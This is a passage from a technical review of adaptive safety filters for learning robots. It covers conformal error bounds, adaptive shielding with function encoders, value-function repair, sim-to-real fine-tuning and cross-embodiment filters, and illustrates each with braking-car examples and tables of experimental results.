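loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

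where coverage is the probability that the bound holds, wᵢ is the weight of past data point i, and dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much swapping that point with the new one would change the probabilities of the data.

The bound is weakest just after a change. When a gust begins, all the stored errors come from calmer air, and every dᵢ may be close to 1. With ρ = 0.9, the weights add up to at most 9, so coverage could fall by as much as 9/10, from a nominal 90% to zero. Forgetting old errors faster shortens the recovery, but it also reduces the total weight, which lowers the highest confidence level at which the bound is finite. At ρ = 0.9, that level can't exceed 90%.

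Pan and colleagues state their coverage guarantee without this loss. In their simulations, coverage started below its target and reached it after about 10 seconds of data, so they collect more data before training the first network.

The guarantee also applies to only one prediction at a time. A 150-second flight has 15,000 control steps, so 90% coverage at each step doesn't mean that 90% of flights will be safe. But an error slightly above D doesn't necessarily cause a violation. In simulation, the drone never violated the constraint even though the coverage target was only 60%.

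The program can't observe the simple model's true error, so it makes a noisy estimate from the change between successive measured states. Pan and colleagues also prove a bound that avoids the estimate by assuming limits on how quickly the dynamics and the trajectory can change. This bound was very cautious in a simulation with one obstacle and a time-varying disturbance, where it kept the robot 2.62 m from the obstacle on average, compared with 0.36 m for the bound based on the estimate and 1.59 m for a robust filter. The real flights used the bound based on the estimate.

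### The violations that remained

In those flights, a Crazyflie flew a figure of eight past two obstacles while three fans produced a wind of 7.6 m/s. It had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle, and the target coverage was 90%. The table gives averages over five flights per filter. The closest approaches are calculated from the average lowest values of the barrier function.

| Filter | Time in violation | Average distance outside the 1 m limit | Closest approach |
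|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.06% | 0.27 m | 1.01 m |
| Robust adaptive, two versions | 53% | 0.06 m | 0.93–0.94 m |
| Neural Barriers, first network after 4.2 s | 1.43% | 0.18 m | 0.88 m |
| Neural Barriers, first network after 20 s | 0.38% | 0.16 m | 0.99 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained once | 0.41% | 0.14 m | 0.98 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained twice | 1.38% | 0.12 m | 0.97 m |

Neural Barriers let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the robust filter did, with far fewer violations than the robust adaptive filters. But the robust filter was still the safest. More pre-training brought the drone closer to the limit but also increased its time in violation, so some of the performance gain came from reduced safety.

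Starting to learn too early was worse. One lap took about 25 seconds, so the training data from the first 4.2 seconds covered only a sixth of the course. With a network trained on that data, the drone spent little time in violation, but at its worst moment it was on average about 12 cm too close, closer than with the robust adaptive filters.

The error margin D probably accounts for much of the improvement over the team's previous system. That system, described in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025), used the same kind of network without a margin and was tested on a different course in a 5 m/s wind. In the windiest parts of that course, the drone violated the safety constraint 35.3% of the time when the network learned in flight, compared with 31.1% for a barrier filter that didn't learn. Pre-training the network reduced its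 violation rate to 15.9%.

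## Shields that estimate hidden dynamics while running

At 10 m/s, the braking car needs 20 m to stop once ice halves its braking to 2.5 m/s². A frozen filter is still set for dry-road braking, so it starts braking 10 m from the wall and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. A robust filter would prevent the crash, but it would also start braking 20 m from the wall on dry roads.

A filter that estimated the braking strength could use the right distance on each road. The estimate has to come from the car's own recent movements, and a car at a steady speed provides no data about its brakes. If the car first brakes 10 m from the wall, even a perfect estimate comes too late. Testing the brakes briefly further back would help, because a tenth of a second of full braking takes 0.5 m/s off the speed on a good road and 0.25 m/s on this one.

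*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter, called an adaptive shield, that estimates hidden dynamics while it runs. The hidden parameters in the main experiments are gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia.

### Function encoders

The shield predicts the robot's movements with a function encoder, a model that writes the dynamics as a weighted sum:

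next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a).

Each g is a neural network called a basis function. Designers train these networks in advance on recordings from many versions of the robot, then freeze them. While the robot runs, a program updates only the coefficients b. It uses least squares, picking the values that give the smallest total squared error on recent transitions.

For the car's brakes, one basis function is enough. Let g be the change in speed that the original brakes would produce in a tenth of a second, which is −0.5 m/s at full braking and −0.25 m/s at half. Suppose the car tries both and measures changes y of −0.26 and −0.11 m/s. Least squares gives

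b = Σ gy / Σ g² = (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.11) / (0.5² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.50.

The brakes therefore have half their original strength, and the car needs 20 m. If the car had not braked, every g would be zero and the formula would give 0/0.

A model bank like LBA-CBF's can select only from the candidates its designers listed. A function encoder can also represent some dynamics that nobody recorded, and *Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu, 2025) describes the limits geometrically. If the recordings cover brakes of 3 and 5 m/s², the encoder can represent brakes of 4 m/s², which lie between them, and brakes of 2.5 m/s², which lie outside that range but are still a multiple of what it has learned. Brakes that fade as they heat up may not match any weighted sum of the basis functions, in which case least squares finds only the closest fit.

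Ingebrand and colleagues tested these cases on a simulated four-legged Ant, training on limb lengths and motor strengths 0.5 to 1 times normal. The function encoder was clearly the most accurate method on weighted sums of the training dynamics. On Ants with values 1.5 to 2 times normal, it was only slightly more accurate than some of the other methods.

The estimate also has to settle quickly. Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025), in *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time*, point out that a robot has to drive on new ground for a while before it has a full batch of data to fit, so they instead correct the coefficients after every measurement and gradually discount older measurements. When they started with all coefficients at zero in a simulator, the predictions on ice became accurate after about five seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 50 m.

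Ward and colleagues also drove a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, between turf and ice. Their model predicted its movements better than a fixed model did, but the robot's planner kept control with either model. They note that terrain makes less difference at moderate speeds.

### How the shield chooses an action

At each step, Kwon and colleagues' shield works as follows:

1. It checks the robot's current clearance. If the robot is too far from any obstacle to reach one in a single step, the task policy's action goes through. The experiments used a fixed distance of 0.275 for this check.
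2. Otherwise, it draws several candidate actions from the task policy.
3. The function encoder predicts where each candidate would lead, usually one or two steps ahead.
4. Each candidate gets a score, the predicted clearance minus 2Γ. Γ is a conformal bound on the prediction error, set so that about 2% of errors exceed it. The factor of 2 is there because a prediction error can misplace both the robot and the obstacle.
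5. The shield picks at random among the highest-scoring candidates with positive scores. If there are none, it executes the candidate with the highest score.

With Γ = 0.03, a predicted clearance of 0.10 gives a score of 0.04, so the action can pass. A predicted clearance of 0.05 gives a score of −0.01. If the predictions become less accurate, Γ grows and the shield requires more clearance.

Like SQRL, the shield has no recovery policy and can choose only among the task policy's proposals. It can also replace a safe action with a safer one, so it isn't a perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' sense. The 0.275 in the first step is fixed, so it has to be large enough for every version of the robot, including one that slides unusually far in a single step.

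The short look-ahead is a bigger problem for the braking car. At 10 m/s, the car travels 2 m in two steps of a tenth of a second, so even with a perfect estimate of the brakes, the shield would let it keep its speed until it was about 2 m from the wall. The estimate improves the predicted next state, but the shield never computes whether the car could still stop from there. Such a short look-ahead suits slow robots that can stop or turn almost at once better.

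### Safety in the task policy's training

Kwon and colleagues also change how the task policy learns. Their "safety-regularized optimization" trains it to maximise

Q_R(s, a) + α Q_safe(s, a),

where Q_R is the expected long-run reward and α sets the weight on safety. Q_safe is minus the share of the state's expected future cost that comes from actions close to a, with each action weighted by how likely the policy is to choose it. Suppose the policy expects ten violations from some state, and swerving left accounts for three of them. Swerving left then gets a Q_safe of −0.3.

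Because Q_safe is a share, it lies between −1 and 0, however large the costs are. Kwon and colleagues argue that this makes α easier to set than the learning rate of a Lagrange multiplier. But a dangerous action that the policy rarely takes gets a penalty close to zero, because it accounts for little of the expected cost.

This training weakens the separation between safety and task because, like SQRL's Lagrange term, it puts part of the safe behaviour in the task policy's weights. The underlying algorithm, RCPO, does the same, since it is a Lagrangian method that already penalises cost. If fine-tuning for reward then erodes that behaviour, the shield may have only dangerous candidate actions to choose from. The policy also receives the coefficients b as an input, so a bad estimate can cause errors in both the policy and the shield at once.

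### Tests on unseen dynamics

The main tests used two simulated robots from Safety Gymnasium, a point robot and a small car. Each robot had four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing buttons, pushing an object and driving in a circle. During training, every episode drew new hidden parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values. The test episodes used values of 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, except for damping in the circle task, which only went up. Every task except the circle also had two extra hazards.

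The parameters stayed constant within each episode, so the shield had to identify unfamiliar dynamics but never had to notice a change.

Kwon and colleagues compared their method with six others, including CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and gave all six the true parameters. This advantage was limited, since in a separate comparison on the point robot, policies given the true values still had about twice the total cost when the parameters varied as when they were fixed.

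On unseen dynamics, the shield and the safety training together gave a good combination of high return and few violations in every task. CPO and one other method also had few violations but earned less reward. The shield and the safety training each did well alone, though usually not as well as both together.

Kwon and colleagues give exact figures only for the training range, where the benefit is less clear. The table shows the percentage of time steps with a violation for the point robot, averaged over three training runs, with α = 1.

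| Task | RCPO | With safety training | With both, 10 candidates | With both, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 2.50 | 2.37 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Button | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| Push | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Circle | 2.47 | 1.55 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

Many of these differences are within the variation between runs. Across both robots, the full method had fewer violations than RCPO in six of the eight tasks with 5 candidates, four with 10, two with 20 and seven with 50. With 50 candidates, it earned less reward than RCPO in six of the eight tasks.

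More candidates should give the shield safer options, so the lack of a trend is surprising. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors and the randomness of the sampling. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate may make the errors worse, because the model is more likely to have overestimated that action's safety when it is chosen from 50 candidates than from 5.

A repeat of the experiment used Lagrangian PPO in place of RCPO. In the point robot's circle task, the safety training cut violations from 13.4% to 2.2% of steps. With the shield added, the rate was between 2.0% and 4.3%, depending on the number of candidates, so the training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In the car's circle task, the shield seems to have helped. Violations fell from 2.6% to 1.7% with the training alone and to between 0.9% and 1.5% with both.

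Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run with the full method than with RCPO. The first check limited this slowdown, since the shield had to score candidates in only 7% to 29% of steps.

Another test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a speed limit and 14 hidden parameters such as limb lengths and motor gearing. The full method again balanced reward and violations better than RCPO did with the true parameter values, including on dynamics outside the training range.

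### The bound on average cost

Kwon and colleagues prove that, in the long run,

average cost per step ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ).

Here δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds its bound, and ε̄ is the long-run share of steps in which no action passes the check. A violation costs 1. If some action passes, a violation requires a prediction error larger than the bound, which has probability δ. If none passes, the proof allows for a certain violation. (It also assumes that the shield draws enough candidates to find a passing action whenever one exists.)

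With δ = 2% and a passing action at every step, the bound allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps. RCPO without a shield had violation rates of 0.6% to 2.5% across the eight tasks, so a 2% limit is not demanding. If 5% of steps have no passing action, the bound rises to 6.9%.

The theorem puts no limit on ε̄, which can be as high as 1. A shield can raise ε̄ by its own decisions. In the car example, if the shield approves full speed until the car is 2 m from the wall, no safe option remains. A filter based on the safe set would prevent this.

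The 2% is also an average over time, so the errors can cluster. They are most likely early in an episode, before the estimate has settled. During the first 100 steps of each episode, the program is still collecting the errors it needs to calculate Γ, and the shield runs without this margin.

### Repairing the safety value

A safety value V accounts for the whole stop, which a two-step prediction can't do. For the car approaching the wall, V = p − v²/(2b), where p is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the braking strength. When a filter has a new estimate of b, it can update V by putting that estimate into the formula.

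Most robots have no such formula, but designers can train a network that takes the changing quantity as an extra input. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) did this for two simulated vehicles, one of which suddenly became less manoeuvrable. That vehicle narrowly avoided a collision when its controller used the updated value, while a controller that kept the old value made over-optimistic decisions. The inputs in *From Space to Time* (2025) include the rate at which a disturbance such as wind varies. Both methods require designers to know in advance which quantity will change.

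Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, recompute the value while the robot operates. They store it on a grid of states and start from whatever approximation is available, such as a trained network. Each iteration replaces the value h(s) at every grid point with

min{ ℓ(s), h(s) + Δ × (the best achievable rate of change of h) }.

ℓ(s) measures the current distance from the failure set and Δ is 0.1 seconds. "Best achievable" means under the best action and the worst disturbance the designers allow for.

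Suppose the car's braking drops to 2.5 m/s² and its filter is given the new figure. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the wall, the old value of h is +5 m, but the correct value is −5 m. Even under full braking, h would fall at 5 m/s, so the first iteration lowers it from 5 to 4.5 m. Each iteration extends the look-ahead by 0.1 s, and h turns negative after 12 iterations.

At 10 m/s, the edge of the safe set moves from 10 m to 14.4 m after ten iterations and to 17.5 m after twenty. It reaches the correct 20 m only after forty, because the car takes four seconds to stop. On real robots, the program ran two to five iterations per second. At that rate, forty iterations would take 8 to 20 seconds, and a car at 10 m/s would travel 80 to 200 m in that time.

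The repair is faster when the old value is nearly right or the stop is short. In one drone test by Tonkens and colleagues, the value settled in under two seconds.

### Safety during the repair

The basic method, RefineCBF, can both shrink and enlarge the safe set, but it may label unsafe states as safe before it converges. After a harmful change, a more careful version, SafeAdapt-RefineCBF, only lowers the values it assigns to states until every state in the set is safe, then allows the set to grow again. HJ-Patch also only lowers values, so it can't correct one that is too cautious. It updates only the grid points near the edge of the set where the value may be wrong, which makes it fast enough to run without a graphics processor.

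Tonkens and colleagues prove that with SafeAdapt-RefineCBF and HJ-Patch, the set of states wrongly labelled safe never grows from one iteration to the next. They point out that this doesn't guarantee the robot's safety, because the robot may already be in a state that the change has made unsafe.

The methods also need an accurate model of the dynamics with known limits on disturbances. The grid restricts them to about four state variables in real time. They suit conditions that change occasionally rather than constantly.

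In simulation, a Jackal robot had to avoid obstacles it detected as it moved. HJ-Patch, running on an ordinary processor, avoided collisions in nine of ten runs. Combining a separate barrier function for each obstacle led to collisions. Recomputing the value from scratch also led to collisions because it was too slow.

On hardware, the researchers compared RefineCBF with a version that wasn't updated when conditions changed. When they knocked a block into a Jackal's path, the updated filter let the robot back up and go around, while the other version drove it into the block. A drone avoided an obstacle hidden behind another one in all ten flights with updates and in none without them. When a fan blew across a narrow passage, the drone got through in nine of ten flights with updates, but without them the wind pushed it into the wall every time.

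Only the fan changed the dynamics; the blocks and obstacles changed the failure set. The drone got its wind readings from a simulated flow sensor rather than working them out from its own movements, and the researchers had fitted limits for different fan speeds beforehand. The comparison therefore shows that updating the value helps when accurate information about the change is available.

### Estimating the dynamics or repairing the value

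| | Adaptive Shielding | RefineCBF |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed during operation | Basis functions, task policy, distance for the first check | Form of the dynamics model, grid |
| Updated | Coefficients b, error bound Γ | Safety value, obstacles, limits on actions and disturbances |
| Needed beforehand | A million recorded steps under varied dynamics | A dynamics model and a first approximation of the value |
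| Source of information about a change | The robot's recent movements | Sensors, simulated in the hardware tests |
| Look-ahead | One or two steps | Grows with each iteration until the value settles |

Neither team fine-tuned a finished task policy for a new reward. Kwon and colleagues trained their policies alongside the shield and then froze them, and Tonkens and colleagues mostly used simple controllers that don't learn. RefineCBF separates safety from the task more fully, because its repair doesn't depend on the policy. Fine-tuning could still reduce the time available for a repair, for example by making the robot drive faster.

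A designer could combine the two methods by using a function encoder to estimate the weaker brakes and passing the estimate to the repair. The repair could treat the estimate's error as a disturbance, but it would need a limit on that error. A conformal bound like Γ could provide one, but errors exceed Γ about 2% of the time, and the proof for the repair requires a limit that always holds.

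## From simulation to real robots

When a robot moves from simulation to the real world, the motors, floors and sensors all change at once. Its task policy then needs fine-tuning, but the safety filter that should protect the robot during fine-tuning may be out of date from the first step.

### Protective Policy Transfer

An early way around this problem was to leave the task policy unchanged and adjust only the point at which a second policy takes over. Yu, Liu and Turk tried this on four simulated legged robots in *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020).

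The researchers first trained a task policy for each robot, varying friction, mass and other properties at random so that the policy would tolerate some differences in them. Then they trained a protective policy, mainly by rewarding it for every step on which the robot stayed on its feet. Its training runs began in states that the task policy had reached, so it learned to take over in mid-stride. A small penalty discouraged it from working against the task, for example by walking backwards.

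A network called the one-step safety estimator determines when the protective policy takes over. It predicts how well that policy would do after one more action by the task policy, much as the braking car's monitor checks whether braking would still work from the next state. When Yu and colleagues instead estimated how well the protective policy would do if it took over immediately from the current state, the average reward in new environments fell from 1,701 to 1,081 on the one-legged Hopper but barely changed on two sturdier robots.

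The switch has two thresholds, which keep the robot from flipping back and forth between the policies. For example, with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, the robot switches to the protective policy when the score drops below 0.6 and switches back once it exceeds 0.8.

In a new environment, a program starts with the most cautious thresholds and relaxes them:

1. It lowers the takeover threshold a little after each trial until the robot falls, then goes back one step.
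2. It lowers the hand-back threshold in the same way until the robot falls again.
3. It keeps the values that earned the highest task reward.

The robot falls at most twice during the search. However, the algorithm as printed can keep values from a trial that ended in a fall, if that trial earned the most reward before the robot fell. Yu and colleagues did not fine-tune the task policy in the new environment, because they expected that to cause many more falls.

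The new environments were also simulated. Three robots were simulated in a different physics engine with a delay added, and the fourth, a Unitree A1, had weaker motors and had to climb shallow steps. The protective policies worked much better after the change than the task policies, presumably because standing upright depends less on the exact dynamics than running does. On the first three robots, the task policies kept the robot safe for an average of 15% to 30% of a full-length run, and the protective policies for 75% to 100%.

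A more thorough search for the thresholds earned more reward on all four robots, but it caused 7 to 10 failed trials per robot.

Changing a threshold can correct an estimator that is too optimistic everywhere. Sue and colleagues made this kind of correction when they raised their filter's threshold for the soft silicone limb. Changing the threshold can't help when the estimator ranks states in the wrong order, because any threshold that blocks the dangerous states also blocks safer ones.

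### SLowRL: a small change to the task policy

*SLowRL* (March 2026) does fine-tune the task policy, but restricts how much of it can change. The method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which engineers developed for large language models. A layer of the network normally multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a small trainable part:

output = W₀x + sBAx,

where s is a fixed scale and A and B are narrow tables. At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column. The added part then computes one weighted sum of the inputs and shifts the outputs in one fixed pattern, in proportion to that sum. For example, it could measure how far the robot leans forward and adjust all the legs accordingly.

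A layer with 256 inputs and 128 outputs has 32,768 weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has 384. Across the whole network, the adapters cut trainable parameters by about 99%. B starts at zero, so the first step on the new robot uses exactly the policy from simulation.

A separate filter protects the robot during fine-tuning. If the robot's posture exceeds a hand-designed limit, such as one on pitch or roll, a recovery policy takes over and returns the robot to a stable stance. The recovery policy learned to do this in simulation under random changes in mass, friction and outside forces, and the same policy serves both trotting and jumping. The paper describes only the adapters and a setting for exploration noise as trainable, so the filter's trigger and recovery policy are frozen.

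The table shows the average number of failures, such as falls, in each fine-tuning run.

| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained, no filter | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All weights trained, with filter | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 adapters, with filter | 0.0 | 2.0 |

These figures need some caution. The paper's text gives 27 failures instead of 17.5 for jumping with all weights trained behind the filter, and it reports no failures for the adapters. It is also unclear about whether the robot fell in simulation or in reality.

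If the table is right, the filter prevented about half of the failures in trotting and three quarters in jumping. The last two rows used the same filter, so the remaining difference came from how the task policy changed. A perfect filter would have protected the robot equally well in both cases, but this filter's protection depended partly on the task policy staying close to its earlier version.

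One possible reason is that the adapters produced smoother commands. During trotting, the change from one action to the next shrank by 89% with adapters and by 39% with full fine-tuning. Abrupt commands may tip a robot over faster than the recovery policy can respond. No test used adapters without the filter, so it's unclear how many failures the adapters would have prevented by themselves.

In a second simulator with different physics, the adapters also regained the original performance faster, taking 38% less time for trotting and 55% less for jumping. Ranks of 2, 4 and 8 did no better than rank 1, even after 230 minutes.

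The researchers report real-robot results only for jumping, on a Unitree Go2. In 60 minutes, the average reward rose from −19 to −7 with adapters, while full fine-tuning behind the same kind of filter levelled off near −15. They don't report how often the robot fell. The hardware test is therefore good evidence that a small update can improve a policy quickly, but it doesn't measure how well the frozen filter worked.

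### What a frozen reward critic does and doesn't show

SLowRL also tried adapting only the policy while freezing its critic, but the policy failed to converge on a good gait. At the end of training, the frozen critic's prediction error was 0.2, compared with 0.007 for a critic with its own adapters.

This critic predicts future reward. PPO uses it to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, roughly by computing

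r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the critic's prediction, s the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Suppose that in simulation a crouched landing was worth 10 and a stiff one 8. On the real robot, weaker motors reduce the value of the crouched landing to 6. A frozen critic still scores it at 10, so fine-tuning pushes the policy towards the worse landing. The rewards that follow can reduce this error, but they don't remove it.

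The result suggests that a safety critic trained in simulation could also go wrong, but it isn't a direct test of one. The two kinds of critic are sensitive to different errors. If a reward critic overestimates every action by the same amount, the policy still learns which action is best. The same error in a safety critic changes which actions pass, because the filter compares the score with a fixed threshold. But a safety critic that only filters actions can be badly wrong far from the threshold without doing harm.

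*SLowRL* reports that learning the safe region purely in simulation was often ineffective because its boundaries didn't match the real robot, but it gives no data for this. The researchers therefore set the limits by hand, though hand-set limits can also become outdated. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the recovery policy may no longer be able to recover from a tilt that the limit still allows.

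### Fine-tuning a filter on real data

If a filter trained in simulation doesn't fit the real robot, its designers can train it further on real data. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid. The task controller was a simple hand-written program that steered towards a goal, so only the filter adapted.

The filter's critics learn the same kind of worst-case score as FAITH's. When they reject a walking command, the filter switches to a safety policy. The filter receives camera images, LiDAR (laser distance) measurements or both.

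For the real data, Li steered the robot by remote control and recorded 157 runs. Fine-tuning updated the safety policy and the critics on these recordings alone. The networks that turn images and laser points into features stayed frozen.

The training signal was the measured distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 m, so the robot could record a violation by walking to within 80 cm of an obstacle, without touching anything.

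Li used the same ten layouts to compare the filters before and after fine-tuning. Each layout had a blue bin close to the robot's straight path. Without a filter, the robot hit the bin every time. The table gives the number of runs out of ten.

| Sensors | Reached goal without collision, before → after | Collided, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2 → 4 | 8 → 5 |
| LiDAR | 5 → 7 | 3 → 1 |
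| Both | 6 → 8 | 2 → 1 |

An improvement of one or two runs could be luck for any one filter, but all six filters improved, including three versions Li tested with an added network that predicts the next observation. Together they had 25 collisions in 60 runs before fine-tuning and 13 afterwards. Each also intervened in a smaller share of steps after fine-tuning, so they didn't become safer merely by taking control more often.

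The camera-only filter was the weakest throughout. Its collision rate rose from 30% of runs in simulation to 80% in real-world tests, while the LiDAR filter's rose only from 20% to 30%. The simulation test was easier for both filters because some runs had no obstacle, so the camera filter's larger increase suggests that the difference between simulated and real images caused much of its trouble.

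The filter is no longer frozen, but it stays separate from the task, because the task reward plays no part in its training.

### When the sensors change

Sensor errors can make a filter unreliable even if its dynamics model is exactly right. Suppose the robot that may approach a wall at no more than 0.5 times its distance per second has a range sensor that reads 20 cm too far. If it starts 2 m from the wall and drives as fast as the filter allows, it hits the wall after about 4.8 seconds, still moving at 0.1 m/s because the sensor still reads 20 cm.

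The adaptive filters described in the previous two sections might not detect a constant offset in the measured position, because they compare the robot's predicted movement with its measured movement. If every position is shifted by the same 20 cm, the measured movement still matches the prediction and the model appears accurate. Only a second sensor, or contact with a wall, would reveal the error.

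Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, provide evidence from a real robot hand. The hand has 16 joints and must move an object between its fingers to one position after another without dropping it. The researchers trained a task policy in simulation, froze it, and then trained a filter that adds a correction δ to the policy's action. For each step without a drop, the filter earned

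1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16),

so a step without any correction earned 1 and larger corrections earned less. The weight w sets how strongly the filter holds back. With w = 0.5, a correction of 0.2 on every joint still earns 0.98. The filter never received the goal as an input. Neither the policy nor the filter learned anything further on the real hand.

They built two versions for each object, one that received the object's exact position from a motion-capture system and one that relied on a depth camera on the wrist. The table shows how many of 300 goals ended in a drop, without and with the filter.

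| Object | Motion capture | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 2 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Rubber duck | 7 → 2 | 12 → 2 |
| Knife | 4 → 1 | 22 → 4 |
| Wineglass | 3 → 1 | 51 → 40 |

With motion capture, the filter cut total drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. The policies reached about as many goals as in simulation, so the simulated dynamics seem to have been accurate enough. The camera versions used the same hand and objects but dropped the wineglass in 17% of attempts without the filter and 13% with it.

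Chuang and colleagues traced the problem to perception by comparing camera-based estimates of the object's position with motion-capture measurements. For the duck and the lightbulb, the estimates were as accurate as in simulation. For the wineglass, the estimated orientation was wrong by more than 45° in 21% of steps, compared with 0.1% in simulation.

Perception errors are only part of the explanation. The knife had similar errors in 22% of steps, yet the filter prevented most of its drops. The wineglass filter was also weak in simulation, where it reduced drops from 4.4% to 3.5%, about the same one-fifth reduction as on the real hand. The estimates also came from the task policy's network, so they don't directly show what the filter's own network got wrong. Most likely, poor images caused many more dangerous moments, and the filter was no better at preventing drops than it had been in simulation.

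Separate weights can't fully protect against this kind of failure. Both networks received the same images, so a misleading image could cause the policy to grip the glass badly and the filter to allow the grip. Giving the filter its own sensor would make a shared failure less likely.

The frozen filter was also less useful in tasks unlike its training. When the arm swung around while the hand turned an object, the hand kept its hold in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 without it. But in a task that involved picking up the duck and setting it upright, successes fell from 7 in 10 trials to 3 with a gentler setting of the filter (w = 1.5). Chuang and colleagues couldn't tell why, but picking up objects was far outside what the policy or the filter had learned.

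### When the body changes

A command that is safe on one robot can be dangerous on another with a different body. If two robot arms move their grippers along the same path, the one with the longer forearm may sweep its elbow into a carton that the other would miss.

*CrossSafe* (September 2026) gives its filter the position and speed of each link of the robot's arm. The filter estimates how a proposed action would move each link relative to the objects around it. The critic scores the links separately and combines the scores with a smooth minimum, so a low score for any one link lowers the total. The same networks can work with arms that have different numbers of joints.

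The simulated tests covered five two-armed robots and five tasks, with a carton in the way. The table compares each robot's collision rates with and without that robot in the filter's training.

| Robot | No filter | Robot in training | Robot new to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
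| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |

A filter can work less well on a robot it wasn't trained on, and this was clearest on the Piper. A filter trained on this robot prevented over two fifths of its collisions, but with the filter that had never trained on it, the Piper had slightly more collisions than with no filter. On the ARX and the UR5, the filter did no worse when the robot was new to it. Each figure in the last column comes from a single trained filter, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

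The Aloha's low rate of 13.3% is less impressive because the robot completed only 2% of its tasks with that filter, compared with 24% without a filter.

The Franka-Panda is the hardest test of transfer, because its arms have seven joints and the other robots' arms have six. The filter still reduced its collisions a little. Three simpler versions of the filter made collisions more frequent than they were with no filter. One left out the extra information about link movement, another left out the treatment of distances and directions, and the third left out both.

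Training on several robots also helped filters transfer to a new one. Filters trained on a single robot had a collision rate of 37.6% on that robot and 54.4% on the others, while filters trained on four robots had a rate of 49.8% on a fifth. But a robot that collides in half of its runs is not safe, and nobody has tested these filters on real arms. A designer who changes a robot's arm would do better to train the filter on the new arm in simulation than to rely on transfer from other robots.

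### Forgetting inside the filter

Updating a filter only on real data is risky because the network can lose what it learned from earlier data, and real data usually cover fewer kinds of danger than a simulator can produce.

Suppose a critic scores an obstacle as wx − 1, where x is the distance in metres reported by the camera, and the robot must stay at least 1 m away. In simulation the camera is accurate, so w = 1 is correct for obstacles both in front of the robot and beside it. On the real robot, the camera reports half the true distance for obstacles in front but the correct distance for those beside it. If the real data contain only obstacles in front, fine-tuning sets w to 2. The critic then scores an obstacle 0.8 m to the side at +0.6, although the robot is already 20 cm too close. Before fine-tuning, it would have correctly scored that obstacle at −0.2.

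Li's fine-tuning could have caused this problem because the training data came only from the real robot. The tests couldn't reveal it because they used one bin near the robot's path. The simulation had also included layouts with two bins, but Li does not report testing those again after the update. The improvement on the single bin is evidence that fine-tuning helped, but it is little evidence about dangers missing from the recordings.

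Small hardware tests are also likely to miss rare failures. A robot that collides in 26% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing ten runs without a collision.

The KUKA experiments by Josifovski and colleagues are weakly reassuring, because the arm stayed safe on average even though nothing protected its safety critic from forgetting. But the joint limits applied throughout the new training, so the critic kept receiving data about them. The greater danger is that a critic forgets a kind of failure the robot no longer encounters.

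One remedy is to keep old unsafe examples in the training data, as FAITH does. Another is to keep the old critic alongside the new one and use the lower of their two scores. For the obstacle 0.8 m to the side, the old critic's −0.2 would override the new critic's +0.6, and the filter would intervene. Li suggests a similar minimum for combining separate camera and LiDAR critics.

Taking the minimum of the two critics' scores preserves every warning from simulation, including the false alarms. An obstacle 1.6 m in front of the real robot appears to be 0.8 m away, so the old critic also scores it at −0.2. The new critic correctly scores it at +0.6, but the minimum is still −0.2. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning is therefore lost wherever the old critic was too cautious.

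Designers can test an updated filter for forgetting by rerunning it on the old simulated failures. This needs no hardware, but the result can mislead because a filter that has adjusted to a real camera may do badly on simulated images without having forgotten the danger they show. To tell forgetting from adjustment to the camera, a team could stage some of the old failures on the real robot, using soft obstacles or, as Li did, a wide safety margin, and compare the filter's scores before and after the update.
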